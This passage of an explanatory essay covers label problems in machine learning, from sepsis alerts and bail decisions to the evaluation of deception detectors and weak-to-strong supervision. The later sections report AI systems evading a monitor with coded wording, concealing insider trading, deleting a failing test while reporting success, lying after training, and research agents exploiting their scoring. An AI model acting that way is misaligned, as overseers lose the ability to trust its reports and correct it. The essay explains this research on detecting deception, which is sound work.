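The label still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues used a definition called Sepsis-3, which in their version requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ damage. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated is therefore labelled as not having sepsis. Alerts can also affect the label. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was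 introduced, which suggests that the change of version did not add to this effect. But the original model had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates could include the same effect.

A silent test avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores, then evaluated it against three official definitions of sepsis. The last column gives the share of alerts that were real at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

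| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (used in research) | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 (used to grade hospitals) | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event (used for public health statistics) | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The result for Sepsis-3 is close to those of Wong and colleagues, which suggests that self-confirming alerts had not inflated their AUROC by much. However, the number of cases varies by a factor of about 2.5 across the three definitions, none of which is a gold standard. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and Sepsis-3 the highest share of correct alerts, so a vendor and a critic could quote different but accurate figures from the same test.

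The AUROC depends even more on which patients are included. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from an emergency department. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and they are easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

It is harder to establish whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and the alerts lead staff to record 50 more patients with mild cases, who all survive, the death rate drops from 20% to 13% even though the same number of people die.

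Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Cost as a label for need

Epic's billing codes are a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the class that matters. The best-known failure of a proxy label comes from programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm for choosing those patients, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Care for sicker people generally costs more, and by some measures of accuracy the proxy worked well.

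At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Better prediction wouldn't help. Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, and that the health system spends 20% less on one group than on equally ill people in another. The programme then admits people in the first group only if they are as ill as people in the second whose care costs more than $12,500. Even perfect cost predictions would reproduce this disparity, and an audit of the labels would find no errors because every recorded cost is correct.

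Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them then worked. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while the trade publication HealthExec gives 84%.

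This is unusually direct evidence about a label, since the developers could change the label and compare who would be selected. The comparison doesn't measure how much healthier the newly selected patients would become. The new label is still a proxy, because a chronic condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it. People who seldom see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are, and some of the original bias could return.

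### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

With a proxy label, every patient at least has a label. In other systems, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial, and social workers who take a child into care can't observe what would have happened at home. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

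Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who have family in the courtroom, which the records don't mention, and 6 of them fail to return. Of the 40 in jail, 16 would have failed to return if released. The true rate for this record is 22%, but a classifier trained on the released defendants learns 10%. Testing it on other released defendants would confirm the 10%. If the court then used it to release everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, all 100 would go free and 22 would fail to return.

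Labeling everyone in jail as someone who would have fled trains the classifier to imitate past judges, including their mistakes. Another method is to weight the known outcomes so that they stand in for the unknown ones. In this example, each released defendant would count as 1.67 people, which gives 10 failures among the 100 defendants instead of the true 22. Weighting works only if released and jailed defendants with the same record carry the same risk. This assumption, that outcomes are missing at random, fails whenever judges use information that isn't in the records. Weighting also can't help with a kind of defendant whom no judge ever releases.

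Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this approach as one of the alternatives to filling in every missing outcome. For example, a court might assign cases to judges at random, with two judges getting 1,000 each.

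- The strict judge releases 600 defendants, and 60 fail to return.
- The lenient judge releases 900, and 135 fail to return.
- The classifier ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and "jails" the riskiest 300. The outcomes of the remaining 600 are known, and 45 of them failed to return.

At the same release rate, the classifier's choices appear to lead to 45 people absconding, compared with 60 for the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes. But if the court doesn't assign cases at random, the lenient judge may have had safer defendants.

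The comparison also assumes that the classifier would have jailed the same 100 people as the lenient judge. Suppose it would have released 40 of them and jailed 40 others instead. We don't know whether the 40 it released would have returned. If none of them had, the classifier's total could be as high as 85, which is worse than the strict judge's. The method is most convincing when the lenient judge jails very few people, and it cannot evaluate the classifier at release rates above that judge's.

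### Patients whose recovery nobody could see

The problem is especially serious when the missing outcome is whether a patient would have lived. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and no one learns whether the patient would have woken up. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover learns to predict when doctors withdraw support. Doctors who trusted the model would withdraw support from similar patients, whose deaths would then appear to confirm its predictions.

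Shen and colleagues studied 2,497 such patients at one American hospital. The outcome was usable for only 1,068, of whom 726 recovered. It was hidden for the other 1,429 because doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them, and organ failure or another cardiac arrest intervened in the remaining 562. In an earlier study, three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment. They chose from seven ranges, and most of their answers were 1% or less.

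The researchers trained models with and without the experts' estimates. For the known outcomes, they report the AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. For the hidden outcomes, they report the average distance between the model's probability and the experts'.

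| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 41 points |
| Boosted trees, with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
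| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The models had similar AUROCs, but their probabilities differed widely for the patients whose outcome was hidden. The models trained without expert estimates were about 41 percentage points away from the experts' probabilities, while the last model was within 5 points.

Both networks that were pulled towards the experts predicted outcomes poorly. Their Brier scores were worse than the 0.218 that would come from predicting 68%, the share who recovered, for every patient with a known outcome. The more strongly pulled network gave low probabilities to nearly everyone, including patients who recovered and patients whom every expert had put above 1%. Near such a low threshold, a small difference can affect whether a family continues treatment. The boosted trees with expert estimates look like a better compromise between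 agreeing with the experts and predicting outcomes.

Shen and colleagues treat the trade-off as a choice that hospitals have to make openly, but part of it comes from missing inputs. The models knew only nine facts about each patient, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Suppose 100 patients look the same on those nine facts. Forty have a known outcome, and 27 of them recovered. The experts gave each of the other 60 a 2% chance of recovery. If the experts are right, the best probability for a new patient with the same nine facts is (27 + 1.2)/100, or 28%. That is far too low for the first group and far too high for the second, so the best probability would look wrong when each group is assessed separately. More inputs might let a model tell the groups apart.

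The experts may not be right, and no future data on these patients can settle it, because the experts estimated what would have happened if life support had continued. When pathologists disagree about a biopsy, by contrast, a later illness may show who was correct. The experts also learned who recovers from practice, where many patients who looked hopeless had their life support withdrawn. Their estimates could therefore share the pessimism that led to withdrawal for these patients.

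### What rules ask of data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

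"Free of errors" is a weak test for the cases above. The cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues examined could have passed it, since the costs were accurate. Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume the data measure, which fits the problem better. A developer who had to write "we assume that cost measures need" might have noticed that the assumption was doubtful.

Developers can do harm if they make a dataset complete by discarding patients with gaps in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with severe disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones, so selecting patients with plenty of data favours sicker ones. For the coma patients, no amount of effort would make the outcomes complete. The phrase "to the best extent possible" allows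 for that, but it gives developers no guidance on what to do instead.

Aviation regulators have looked for ways to measure whether a dataset is complete. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on AI in March 2024 and paid three contractors to test methods that might satisfy it. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the contractors' final report, has no legal force. The contractors tested the methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection and collision avoidance for drones. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no method they tested could isolate even a few of them, and every method needed careful interpretation by experts. The contractors advise starting with a written description of the conditions in which the system will operate, deriving from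 it what the data must contain, and then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is still missing.

That procedure assumes that people agree on the labels, but in aviation they sometimes don't. International rules require a country to investigate a "serious incident" but not an ordinary "incident". Investigators in the same agency can classify the same event differently, according to *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Siow, 2025). Siow trained a classifier on 475 published investigations to make these decisions more consistent. It matched the agencies' labels 77% of the time, compared with about 60% for calling everything an ordinary incident. The data contained only events that an agency had investigated. If an agency relied on the classifier and it mislabeled a serious incident as an ordinary one, the agency might not investigate, and there would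 then be no report to correct the label.

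## Detecting deception in AI systems, where the label depends on intent

A deception detector is a classifier that marks a language model's replies as honest or deceptive. The correct label depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and the reply alone may show neither. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set in which one model gives the same reply, "I do not know the answer," 190 times. The test set labels 112 of these replies as honest and the other 78 as lies, because in those 78 cases the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer.

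Developers want deception detectors in case a model behaves well in safety tests only to pass them. To test a detector, they need replies they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue that developers don't yet have the replies they need. The researchers focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

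They take a practical view of belief, in which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it helps predict what the model does. This works fairly well for a dog. We know that it wants food, so we can infer what it believes about the food from where it goes. With a language model, we are unsure about both what it wants and what it believes. In a chat, its only actions are more statements, so if two of them conflict, no separate action shows which one it believes.

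### Three ways to misread a transcript

Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. When asked for the capital of France, it tells Bob "Paris" and Alice "Lyon". The answer to Alice looks deceptive, but training may only have linked her name to wrong answers. A deceptive strategy would depend on what Alice believes, just as a poker player would drop a bluff if the opponent had seen the cards. To tell a conditioned response from a strategy, researchers can therefore change what Alice knows. If she says she has an atlas open at the right page and still gets "Lyon", a conditioned response is the more likely explanation.

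Real cases are harder to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have been deliberately evading the monitor, or it may have learned the wording as a habit. Smith and colleagues expect a habit because the task was so narrow, but they would want further experiments before labelling the case.

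Role-play causes a different problem. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience, and these descriptions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such instructions in real use, all but the smallest rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have raised doubts about the prompts, so the answers don't show how the models treated the scene while playing it.

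Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it then described itself as Qwen. Without that instruction it calls itself Gemini, so a rule that compares answers across conversations would label the Qwen answer a lie. The researchers then told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity again. After MASK prompts, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. After the Qwen prompt it usually didn't, unless the prompt had said "pretend". They conclude that the plain instruction had changed the model's belief, which would make the answer honest. But a model that was keeping up a lie would also keep calling itself Qwen when questioned.

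Adding more labellers wouldn't settle any of these cases, because they would all lack the same input.

### Labelling falsehoods instead of intent

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems. One is to ignore intent and label known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector that caught them all would also catch any scheming model that used one. But the labels still depend on what the model believes, and a model can state a known falsehood out of habit or as part of a role.

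Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this kind of rule in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. To establish the model's belief, they generally ask a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Consistent answers count as a belief. A second language model then identifies what the model's reply to the original prompt implies about the proposition. If this contradicts the belief, the reply counts as a lie. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies. By this rule, ten leading models from early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of the examples.

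The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after each reply and asked whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. These results are decent evidence that the labels track known falsehoods, but they are little evidence of intent, since a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements were false. For the type of example that includes the White House scene, there isn't even a check on belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples have no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts. Their labels therefore depend on the assumption that the model believed the prompt.

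MASK can also miss deception. In another example, a church's assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The assistant says yes, but makes up a reassurance that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because the proposition is only about whether the staff know. Smith and colleagues found that a language model reading whole transcripts often disagreed with MASK, and they frequently agreed with the language model. They consider such errors less serious when MASK is used for its main purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than when it is used to test a detector on individual replies.

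Liars' Bench, a collection of about 73,000 model replies compiled by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), has similar rules. In one part, a user with a harmful aim asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology or hacking. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is worded harmlessly. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, took the replies from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and had another language model check the answers marked as correct. The checking model disagreed with the marked answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

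A wrong answer key doesn't always make the label wrong, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. But the imbalance is a reason to suspect that some labels are wrong. If a question has no clear answer, a model's choice may shift with the wording, and the rule would label the shift as a lie. If all the disputed lies were actually honest answers, even a flawless detector would appear to miss a third of the lies. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are unsure how much this affects published results.

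### Four other sources of labels

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes a plan to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues consider this evidence sound for current models. But a lie that the reasoning doesn't mention gets the label "honest". This is instance-dependent noise, and as with the school filter's veiled threats, it affects the cases hardest to detect. A detector trained on these labels might learn only to recognise deceptive wording, and a test with the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal this flaw. Future models may also plan without writing anything down, or disguise what they write.

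Researchers can instead train a model to deceive. This gives them many lies about a secret they chose, from a model that doesn't confess as soon as someone asks. But it doesn't show whether the training created a belief or only a habit of producing certain false sentences. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. Confessions are a poor check because models can confess falsely. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time.

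The researchers therefore built 13 models. One kind was trained to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The translation is useful evidence because it depends on the belief without stating it. On unfamiliar tasks of this type, the models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on which version of Qwen they were built from. To label individual lies, the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the belief.

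Deception "in the wild" is a fourth source. For example, a software agent may delete a failing test and then report that all tests pass. Such behaviour is worth catching whatever its cause. However, a realistic task allows more explanations than a simple chat, such as a misread instruction or a habit that training happened to reward, so the label may be even less certain. Smith and colleagues also think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings.

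The last option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could show that this had worked unless they had confirmed cases of strategic deception, and a company would want such evidence before it stopped using a model because a detector had flagged it. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that does not require labels for individual statements. Two copies of a model play a game in which lying helps a player win, and only one copy can consult the detector. If neither had the detector, each should win half of the games. If the copy with the detector wins 60%, the detector provides useful information, but that information may not be about lying. In the party game Werewolf, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector that merely recognised werewolves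 would do well. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on other games to rule this out.

### What the detectors pick up

Many deception detectors are linear probes, which compute a score as a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). To train it, the researchers gave a model simple statements about the world, each after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and used the instruction as the label. They left out the last five tokens (pieces of words) of each statement, so the training data included "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. The probe therefore had to detect the effect of the instruction rather than the falsehood itself.

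The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included hidden insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In the insider trading test, a model playing a trading bot acts on a forbidden tip and conceals this from its boss, so the doubts about role-play also apply to those labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected the threshold, the share caught on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

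The same method can do worse than guessing on other lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues used it on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts. A different pair of training instructions, about dishonesty under pressure, raised this to 0.697, but they chose that pair after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

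Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They asked models that were hiding the user's gender whether their last response had been deceptive, and recorded the models' activations at the answer. A probe trained on half of these replies had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other half, while probes trained on other kinds of lie scored at most 0.43.

A near-perfect score within one dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects lies, because the probe can use any feature that happens to separate the two labels. In the part of Liars' Bench that contains the 190 identical replies, nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge. A rule that uses no activations and only checks whether a reply denies knowing the answer has an AUROC of 0.916 there.

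Al Zami and colleagues removed this shortcut by scoring detectors on only the identical replies. Their main detectors, built by comparing activations from deceptive and honest role-play, did no better than random weights on two of four models. They built another detector by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The lies and honest denials still followed different questions, so even this test doesn't completely isolate belief. Pooling several detectors with a statistical model of the unobserved class wouldn't help either if they all respond to the wording.

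The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues built provide a harder test. The table shows median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), on which guessing scores 0.50. The first column covers models instructed to lie, and the second covers models trained to lie.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
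| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this score to their labels. They had kept only lies visible in the reasoning, so the detector read the same evidence that had produced the labels.

The first probe failed partly because its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for the trained lies. Its AUROC on those lies was 0.75, so it still tended to rank them above honest replies. However, a better threshold may not be enough for practical use. On Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors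 can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

### When the labeller knows less than the model

The tests so far use questions whose answers the researchers mostly know. A very capable model could lie about something that no labeller can check, such as whether a million lines of code contain a hidden flaw. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human labeller. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels for comparison. Their measure is

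performance gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak labeller is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the weak labeller and the ceiling.

That is roughly what happened when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward models.

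The student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task from earlier training, and the labels are only needed to draw out that knowledge. But the student may instead learn to predict the labeller's judgements, including the mistakes. Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 programs correctly except for 100 with subtle flaws, which the labeller marks as safe. A student that learns which programs are safe will disagree with 100 labels, while one that learns to predict the labeller will disagree with none, so training favours the second. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate this risk, because future models will probably represent human judgement well, whereas GPT-4 may have had no existing representation of a small model's mistakes.

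In later theoretical work, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate labeller isn't always the best teacher. A labeller who is wrong at random on 20% of examples could do less harm than one who is wrong on 10%, all on one topic. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise attributes the remaining gap partly to systematic mistakes, and tries to learn which labels to trust. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long overfits to the weak labels. As with other wrong labels, though, stopping early won't remove systematic errors.

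By 2026, AI systems were doing this research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem with two small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Agents based on Claude then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

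The agents made progress by sending their attempts to a server that scored them. The score, like the formula above, requires correct labels for the test examples. Researchers have correct labels for standard language tasks, but for strategic deception they would first have to solve the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues describe.
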